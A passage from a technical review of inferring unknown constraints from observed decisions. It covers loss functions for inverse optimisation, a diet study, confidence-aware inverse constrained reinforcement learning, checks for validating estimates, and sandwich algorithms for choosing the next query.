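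A safety margin can enlarge the fitted set to avoid excluding decisions that people really made, or shrink it to avoid constraint violations. To handle noisy data, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh suggest fitting constraints that allow every point in an uncertainty set around each observation. If each coordinate might be off by 0.1, the fitted set in the running example must contain the square from 0.9 to 2.1. That square's best point for the new objective is (2.1,2.1), which is infeasible. The eroded hull instead uses the same margin to shrink the original square, and its best point is (1.9,1.9), with a value of 5.7.

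An observer should not use the hypothesis class to adjust the degree of conservatism. Assuming a narrower class can enlarge the inner set, but wanting a larger set is not evidence that the assumption is true. A larger inner set may not help with the task either. In the running example, knowing what each constraint measures enlarges the inner set, but the best certified value of 2x1 + x2 is still 6.

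### Loss functions that choose one set

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's method has no explicit setting for caution, so the degree of caution depends on the loss function. They propose five loss functions for choosing among the sets that fit the data. Most of these use the slack, which measures how far observation pk is inside constraint i:

dik = ai·pk − bi

The loss functions were tested on the five decisions of the running example, with four unknown constraints. The known constraints required x1 + x2 to be at least 1, and the cut from (2,2) required the sum to be at most 4.

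| Loss function | What it favours | Result with five observations |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Constraints close to ones the user proposes | The proposal itself if it allows every observation, otherwise a slightly altered version |
| Indifference | Nothing, because the loss is always zero | The largest possible set, an endless strip |
| Adjacency | Small total slack | The constraint x2 ≥ 1, four times |
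| Fairness | The same total slack for every observation | Four different constraints around the observations |
| Compactness | At least one constraint close to each observation | Three different constraints, each through two observations |
| Fairness, then adjacency | Small total slack among the fairest solutions | The convex hull |

Adherence produces an estimate only as good as the user's proposal. If the user proposes a huge box that contains all the observations, the method returns that box. With indifference, every candidate is equally good, so the solver could just as well return the hull.

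Adjacency returns the same constraint repeatedly because it finds each constraint by solving the same problem separately. In a second test, with 19 observations and six unknown constraints, adjacency returned the same constraint six times and left the feasible set unbounded. Fairness and compactness both gave bounded sets.

The fairness loss spreads the constraints around the observations but does not control the size of the set. If the four constraints are the sides of a box, moving a point to the right adds as much slack on the left as it removes on the right, so every observation has the same total slack, however large the box is. Anyone implementing this loss also needs to correct the published formula, because it adds up each observation's deviation from the average without taking absolute values, which always gives zero.

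Using adjacency as a second step pulls the constraints inwards, but the hull is not the only solution. Suppose the solver returns x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 2 twice each, with no separate limits on x2. Every observation still has a total slack of 2, as in the square, so both losses are unchanged. Together with the known constraints, these limits leave a region of area 3 that includes the infeasible point (1,0). An observer who wants the hull should compute it directly.

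The separation distance that Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use with rejected examples favours estimates near the inner set, because it pushes constraints as far from the rejected decisions as the accepted ones allow. If (2.4,1.2) is the only rejected example, this gives x1 ≤ 2, the edge of the square, rather than the halfway line at 2.2.

### The diet study

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh also applied their method to 100 daily records of how many servings of 26 foods a person ate. Eight known constraints limited nutrients, calories and the number of servings. They inferred 30 more constraints, using fairness and then compactness, and recommended diets for two objectives, maximising protein and minimising sodium.

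With only the known constraints, the high-protein diet included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage a day. The inferred constraints led to more foods in moderate amounts. The low-sodium diet went from three foods to six. The researchers also measured each diet's distance from the recorded days by adding up the differences in servings across all foods.

| Objective | Average distance, known constraints only | Average distance, with inferred constraints |
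|---|---|---|
| Maximise protein | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Minimise sodium | 19.0 | 14.5 |

The new diets look more realistic, but nobody tried them. The comparison also used the same 100 days that determined the constraints, so it does not test whether the person would accept a new menu.

The choice of loss function also did not affect how much protein the diet could provide. The optimality cut makes the best recorded day optimal in every candidate set, so the recommended diet could contain no more protein than that day's diet. The person could get the same amount by repeating that day's diet. The degree of caution affects the achievable value only when the objective changes or the new task has different known constraints.

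### Requesting a confidence level

Subramanian and colleagues let the user set the degree of caution as a confidence level. Their method, confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning (CA-ICRL), aims to return a constraint that is, with the requested confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

The earlier one-variable example shows why the average constraint is not cautious enough. After ten decisions, the posterior average of the limit θ is 1.11M, but the probability that θ is at least this high is only 35%. An observer who used the average would probably allow infeasible values. To be 90% confident of avoiding this, they should set the limit at 1.01M, which θ exceeds with 90% probability.

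CA-ICRL applies this idea to trajectories. Let φ be the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. The method describes its uncertainty about φ with a beta distribution and, for a confidence level λ, uses the value φ* for which

P(φ ≥ φ*) = λ

The two beta distributions compared earlier both have an average of 0.9. At 90% confidence, φ* is 0.77 with parameters (9,1) and 0.86 with (90,10), so more evidence allows a looser constraint at the same confidence.

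The method works as follows:

1. A neural network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and returns two numbers between 0 and 1. These count as partial evidence that the trajectory is feasible or infeasible, and together they determine the beta distribution.
2. The method calculates φ* for the requested confidence.
3. A policy learns to maximise reward while keeping the average of 1 − φ* below a small threshold.
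4. The method adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more likely under the maximum-entropy model, with φ* measuring feasibility, and repeats the process.

Step 3 of the published algorithm puts the upper limit on φ* instead of 1 − φ*. Implementing it as written would favour unsafe trajectories.

The paper's driving example also reverses the direction of the guarantee. In the example, the true safe gap between cars is at least as large as the learned minimum gap 90% of the time. For the learned constraint to be stricter, the learned gap has to be at least as large as the true one.

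### Detecting too few demonstrations

With few demonstrations, a high confidence level produces a very strict constraint, and the resulting policy earns little reward. The user therefore also specifies a minimum reward. If the policy earns less than this minimum, CA-ICRL reports that there are not enough demonstrations, and the user can collect more or accept a lower confidence level.

In a test with a simulated walking robot, Subramanian and colleagues requested 80% confidence and raised the minimum reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200. Higher rewards required more demonstrations. In another test, they used 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in each case, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

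However, a low reward does not always mean that more demonstrations would help. In the running example, a user who demanded a value of 6.5 for 2x1 + x2 would keep collecting decisions forever, because the true maximum is 6.2.

### How CA-ICRL performed

The main experiments used five simulated robots with limits on position, and two highway tasks based on recordings of human drivers. One highway task required a gap of at least 20 metres between cars, and the other limited speed to 40 metres per second. Subramanian and colleagues compared CA-ICRL with four other methods and repeated each experiment 50 times.

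At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories with a violation fell below 30% for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task that was difficult for all the methods. CA-ICRL generally had fewer violations and higher rewards than the other methods, including in the highway tasks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that its rewards were higher because it was cautious from the start, while the other methods first had to unlearn aggressive behaviour.

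They also varied the confidence level for the walking robot among 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, using 150 demonstrations. Both violations and rewards fell as the confidence level rose. Levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance in their experiments, but this range reflects the rewards in those tasks, not how serious a violation would be elsewhere.

These results support the confidence levels only indirectly. If the learned constraint is strict enough in 70% of runs and the policy always obeys it, at most 30% of trajectories can violate the true constraint. But a low violation rate does not show that the learned constraint is strict enough that often, because a policy may rarely break the true constraint even if the learned one is too loose. Another test measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the true labels of 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. On four of the five robots, CA-ICRL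 did better than an earlier method that also learns a distribution, and on the pendulum it did about as well.

### What the confidence level assumes

The guarantee depends on the beta distribution being correct. The network is trained to maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations, which does not ensure that the distribution is wide enough. As with the posterior inner set, the confidence level applies to one case at a time, so the confidence that the constraint is strict enough for several trajectories at once can be lower.

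CA-ICRL also assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrators never make mistakes. In the robot experiments, the researchers ensured this by training an expert on the true constraint and keeping only the trajectories that didn't violate it. A real demonstrator who sometimes violates the constraint could make the learned constraint too loose, whatever confidence level is chosen.

Even when the constraint is correct, individual trajectories can violate it, because CA-ICRL, like CoCoRL, limits only an average over trajectories. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one, which every trajectory must satisfy. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy that never violates the true constraint.

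The method also needs a simulator, and it takes a lot of computation because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still need data from new trials, in which the agent may violate the constraint while learning. Requesting a higher confidence makes the learned constraint stricter but does not make those trials safe enough to run on a real road.

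## Testing the estimate and choosing the next observation

An estimate usually agrees with the records used to build it, so only new evidence can show whether it is right. The observer can get some of this evidence by setting aside records before fitting. The rest has to come from the decision-maker, who will answer only a limited number of questions.

### Checks to run, in order

The observer should first set aside whole cases for testing, such as every record of one patient or one robot run. If the estimate will be used with new oncologists, the observer should set aside all the records of some oncologists. Holding out random rows is not enough if some rows are copies of others, as in the radiotherapy study. The labels in that study are also weak, because Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi gave each perturbed plan the label of its original without having an oncologist review the new plan. They repeated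 the random split 50 times and found averages of 95% to 100% on every measure. The repetition rules out a lucky split as the explanation, but the copies could still have inflated the averages.

What a held-out decision shows depends on where it falls:

| Held-out decision | In the inner set | In the undecided region | Outside the outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | As expected | Normal, and enlarges the inner set | A cut, a label or the hypothesis class is wrong |
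| Rejected | A label or the hypothesis class is wrong | Normal, and shrinks the outer set | As expected |

Next, the observer should count the two kinds of error separately. A false acceptance is a rejected decision that the estimate includes, and a false refusal is an accepted decision that it excludes. The radiotherapy data contain 84 accepted plans and 21 rejected ones, so a set that included every plan would classify 80% of them correctly. The fitted set excluded about 95% of rejected plans, which was the study's weakest result. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi attribute this to the small number of rejections. Each test set had only about eight rejected plans, and even if the fitted set excluded all of eight independent rejected plans, its false acceptance rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

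The term "false positive" is best avoided. In the radiotherapy study it would mean a bad plan that the estimate accepts, but in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* it means a safe state marked as unsafe.

The third check is to look for rejected decisions inside the convex hull of the accepted ones, which Berman, Murzabulatov and Raskhodnikova call the natural test of convexity. The membership program from the inner set can find these decisions and show which records to re-examine. With d variables, it can always express such a decision as a weighted average of at most d + 1 accepted ones, so a contradiction among treatment plans with 14 measures involves at most 16 records, 15 accepted and one rejected.

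Finding no violation of convexity is weak evidence when there are few records. For black-and-white figures in the plane, Berman and colleagues prove that the number of random labelled points needed to detect a violation grows as ε^(−4/3), where ε is the share of the area that would have to change to make the figure convex. Detecting a 1% departure therefore takes about 22 times as many points as detecting a 10% departure.

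If the records contain no contradiction, the observer can ask whether midpoints between accepted decisions are feasible. A single refused midpoint disproves convexity. In the running example, the five decisions form ten pairs, whose midpoints include eight new points. With the pillar described earlier, only one of these is infeasible, the point (1.75,1.25) halfway between (2,1) and (1.5,1.5). If the pillar covered only the part where x1 is at most 1.7 and x2 is at most 1.2, all eight would be feasible.

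A feasible midpoint is even weaker evidence of convexity in high dimensions. Blais and Bommireddi (2020) construct sets that are far from convex, yet the segment between two random points almost always stays inside. In *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing*, Chen, De and colleagues (2024) prove that any test that never rejects a convex set needs more questions as the number of dimensions grows, even if it chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. So the observer should pick pairs of decisions whose midpoints the application gives reason to doubt, such as plans made with different machine settings.

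The observer should repeat the fit with each record removed in turn. Removing (1.5,1.5) from the running example changes nothing, but removing any corner of the square halves the inner set, and removing any of the three optimality cuts makes the outer set unbounded. A large change shows that the estimate depends on that record, so the observer should verify it first. It does not mean that the record is wrong, since all the records in this example are correct.

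### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Suppose an estimate of the running example is correct except that it puts the upper limit on x1 at 2.25 instead of 2.2. Only 2.3% of its area is infeasible, so a test on random points from the estimate would rarely find a problem. But if the observer maximises a linear objective with a uniformly random direction over the estimate, the chosen point is infeasible 37.5% of the time. Every objective that selects one of the two corners at x1 = 2.2 in the true set selects a corner at x1 = 2.25 in the estimate.

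An optimiser picks the best point in the estimate, so if the estimate contains even one infeasible point that is better than the true optimum, the chosen point will be infeasible. Infeasible points with worse values do no harm, and neither does leaving out feasible points, unless they were the best ones. A low average error rate therefore does not ensure a good choice, because the errors that matter are those among the points with the best values.

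So the observer should also test the decisions that the estimate produces. They can solve a sample of the tasks they expect to face and show the results to the decision-maker. If the decision-maker accepts all 20 out of 20 independent proposals, the refusal rate for such tasks is at most 14%, with 95% confidence.

### Measuring the gap between the two sets

The gap between the inner and outer sets shows how much about the feasible set remains uncertain. Observers can measure this gap in several ways. *Outer approximation algorithms for convex vector optimization problems* (2021), for example, reports both a volume and a distance. The figures below leave out the rejected decision (2.4,1.2), so the inner set is the unit square and the outer set is the triangle with corners (1,1), (3,1) and (1,3).

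The undecided region has volume 1 in this example. Volume is easy to understand in the plane but misleading in high dimensions. If the outer set is the inner set enlarged by 10% in every direction, it has 1.21 times the inner set's area in two dimensions but 3.8 times its volume in 14.

The largest distance is how far a point of the outer set can be from the nearest point of the inner set. Here it is also 1, the distance from (3,1) to (2,1).

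The difference between the best objective values over the outer and inner sets depends on the objective. For 2x1 + x2 it is 7 − 6 = 1. For x1 + x2 it is zero, because the maximum is 4 over both sets. An observer who only maximises x1 + x2 has nothing more to learn, although half of the outer set is undecided.

This last measure matters most when the observer will optimise over the estimate, because it bounds what the observer could lose by staying in the inner set. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, for example, propose inferring a region to see how solutions change under new objectives. If the future objectives are unknown, the largest distance is the best substitute. For convex sets, it equals the largest difference in best value over all linear objectives whose coefficient vector has length 1.

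### Choosing the next question

Suppose the decision-maker is willing to find the best decision for an objective that the observer chooses. For a direction u of length 1, let

gap(u) = (highest u·x in the outer set) − (highest u·x in the inner set)

If the decision-maker answers with p, p joins the inner set, so the highest value of u·x in that set is at least u·p. The answer also gives the cut u·x ≤ u·p, so the highest value in the outer set is at most u·p. The gap in direction u therefore falls to zero whatever the answer is, and asking about the direction with the largest gap is certain to close that gap.

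Methods that apply this rule are called sandwich algorithms. Lammel and Küfer (2023), in *The convergence rate of the Sandwiching algorithm for convex bounded multiobjective optimization*, describe a version for convex sets that Kamenev published in Russian in 1996:

1. For each facet of the inner set, take the direction that points straight out of it and calculate the gap.
2. Choose the facet with the largest gap, and stop if that gap is zero.
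3. Ask for the best decision in that direction.
4. Add the answer to the convex hull, add its cut to the outer set, and repeat.

The algorithm only needs to check the facets of the inner set. If the gap at every facet is zero, the outer set satisfies all the inequalities that define the inner set, so the two sets are the same.

The next table compares three possible questions in the running example.

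| Question | Answer | Inner area | Outer area | Undecided area | Difference in best 2x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximise 2x1 + x2 | (2.2,1.8) | 1.1 | 1.84 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Maximise x1 | (2.2,1) | 1.1 | 1.68 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Maximise x2 | (1,3) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An observer whose next task is to maximise 2x1 + x2 should ask about that objective, because one answer solves the task. The question about x2 reduces the undecided area most but does not help with this task.

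An observer who does not know the next task should follow the general rule. The gap is 1 for both x1 and x2, but only 0.45 for 2x1 + x2 once its coefficients are scaled to length 1. Suppose the observer asks about x1 and then x2, and gets the answers in the table. The widest remaining gap is then in the direction 5x1 + x2, and asking about it gives (2.2,1.8). After these three questions, the inner and outer sets both equal the true set, whereas random objectives required 23 decisions for a 95% chance of showing every corner.

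The rule depends on the units. Recording x1 in grams instead of kilograms makes its gap 1,000 times as large, so the algorithm will almost always choose x1 for the next observation. *A dual algorithm for approximating Pareto sets in convex multi-criteria optimization* (Bokrantz and Forsgren, 2011) avoids this by rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1.

Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, want to prove that a system's failure probabilities stay within a known safe region, whatever policy controls it. They treat the unit of measurement as an explicit choice. Their score for a direction is the amount by which the outer set extends beyond the safe region, divided by the extent of a chosen unit shape in the same direction. The highest score, if positive, is the number of units by which the safe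 region would have to grow to contain the outer set. Finding the next question usually took less computation with a cube or the safe region itself as the unit than with ordinary distance, and this sped up verification in their tests.

The same idea can reduce the number of questions here. Suppose a machine can handle any x1 up to 2.5, and the observer only wants to know whether the decision-maker will ever exceed that. The outer set allows x1 values up to 3, so the observer asks for the maximum of x1. The answer is 2.2, which shows that the decision-maker will stay within the machine's limit, so the observer doesn't need to find out whether (1,3) is feasible.

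The number of questions needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In the plane, Fruhwirth, Burkard and Rote (1989) show in *Approximation of convex curves with application to the bicriterial minimum cost flow problem* that two sandwich rules reduce the distance between the inner and outer curves quadratically, so doubling the number of questions cuts the distance to about a quarter. For convex sets in q dimensions, the general rate in *Convergence Rates for ℓp Norm Minimization in Convex Vector Optimization* (2026) guarantees only that the error of an outer approximation falls as k^(−1/(q−1)) after k steps. At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many steps in four dimensions and 8,192 times as many in 14.

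*Enhancement of sandwich algorithms for approximating higher dimensional convex Pareto sets* (2011) reports accurate results from significantly fewer optimisations, including in a four-dimensional radiotherapy problem, and Bokrantz and Forsgren designed their algorithm for up to about ten objectives. But a computer solves the optimisations in those problems. An observer who has to question a busy oncologist should ask only about the objectives that future plans will use.

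Some decision-makers can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot optimise. The observer can then test points between the best decision in the inner set and the best one in the outer set, halving the interval each time. On the segment from (2,2) to (3,1), the decision-maker would refuse (2.5,1.5) and (2.25,1.75) and accept (2.125,1.875). After these three answers, the observer knows the limit to within an eighth of the segment's length, whereas one optimal decision would give it exactly.

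If answers may miss the optimum by up to ε, each question reduces the gap to at most ε instead of zero, so more questions are not worth asking once the largest gap is close to ε. The answers should not count towards the sample size in a guarantee about new decisions, because they are not random draws from ordinary practice.

### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

A robot's demonstrator usually has one fixed objective, such as a short path, so the observer has to vary the start and goal instead. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, does this with an algorithm called GP-ACL:

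1. Use the KKT conditions to find the states where each demonstration presses against the unknown constraint, and which way the unsafe side lies.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an average and an uncertainty at every point. Here the function is zero on the constraint's boundary and positive in the unsafe set.
3. Draw several functions from this distribution. Each describes one possible shape for the unsafe set.
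4. On the boundary of each shape, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
5. Choose a start and goal that should make the best path touch that point, collect the demonstration and repeat.

For the last step, suppose the unsafe set bulges outwards at the chosen point. The algorithm moves slightly inside the bulge, then searches both ways along a line parallel to the surface until it reaches positions that are probably safe, which become the start and goal. The straight path between them is blocked, so the demonstrator has to go round the bulge, which reveals its shape. If the surface curves inwards, searching at right angles to it works better. The algorithm does not know which case applies, so it requests a demonstration for each.

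The requirement that starts and goals be "probably safe" is weak. Most need only a 55% probability of being safe, and some only 30%, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a person in the room. The published formula for this probability also has the wrong sign, so implementing it as written would select positions that are probably unsafe.

The paper compares GP-ACL with choosing starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points that each method misclassified.

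| Simulated robot | Random choice | GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, three obstacles | 2.1%, 0.9%, 5.1% | 0.04%, 0%, 0.4% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Point robot in the plane, four obstacles | 1.0%, 1.3%, 3.5%, 3.1% | 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 2.4% |
| Point robot in three dimensions | 2.8% | 0.9% |

GP-ACL made fewer errors in every test, and about seven times fewer with the quadcopter. The quadcopter has 12 state variables, but its obstacle has only three dimensions, and no constraint in the table has more. The paper also tested a robot arm with a seven-dimensional constraint, in simulation and on real hardware, but it reports no accuracy figures for the arm because sampling such a large space is difficult. Instead, it shows pictures of slices of that space, which also favour GP-ACL.

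The percentages also combine both kinds of error and cover the whole space, much of which is easy to classify. For the unicycle, the paper notes that random choice did well inside the obstacles and made most of its mistakes near their edges, where a robot looking for the shortest path will go.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected decision lies inside the hull | Wrong label, a refusal that expressed a preference, or a set that is not convex | Re-examine the records that the membership program uses, or build a separate hull for each mode |
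| An accepted decision violates a cut | The "optimal" decision was not optimal, the objective was wrong, or the constraints changed | Widen the margin, drop the cut or separate the periods |
| No set fits all the records | Contradictory labels, or too narrow a hypothesis class | Remove records one at a time to find the conflict, or broaden the class |
| The estimate does well on random rows but badly on new cases | Copies or templates in the data | Split by case, and count cases instead of rows |
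| Few false refusals but many false acceptances | A missing constraint, or too little caution | Collect rejected decisions near the boundary, or move towards the inner set |
| Old decisions pass, but the decision-maker refuses new proposals | The optimiser is exploiting errors in the estimate | Add the refusals, and ask for the best decision under the same objective |
| Removing one record changes the estimate greatly | The record is an error, or the only evidence for that part of the set | Verify it, and look for a second decision nearby |
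| More records do not reduce the gap | The decision-maker keeps solving the same task | Ask about the direction with the largest gap |
| The outer set is unbounded | No recorded objective pushed in that direction | Ask about that direction, or add a limit known from the application |

### What to report

Anyone who publishes or hands over an estimated feasible set should state:

- the forward problem, including which objectives and constraints were known
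- the hypothesis class, and the reason for believing that the true set belongs to it
- how many independent cases the data contain, and who labelled them as feasible, optimal or rejected
- whether the estimate is an inner set, an outer set or something between them, and how the degree of caution was chosen
- the limits assumed for measurement errors, wrong labels and suboptimal decisions
- the numbers of false acceptances and false refusals among held-out cases, with the number of cases behind each
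- the difference in best value between the inner and outer sets for each objective the user is likely to have
- how many optimised proposals the decision-maker reviewed, and how many they refused
- the records whose removal would change the estimate most
- the period, people and conditions that the data cover
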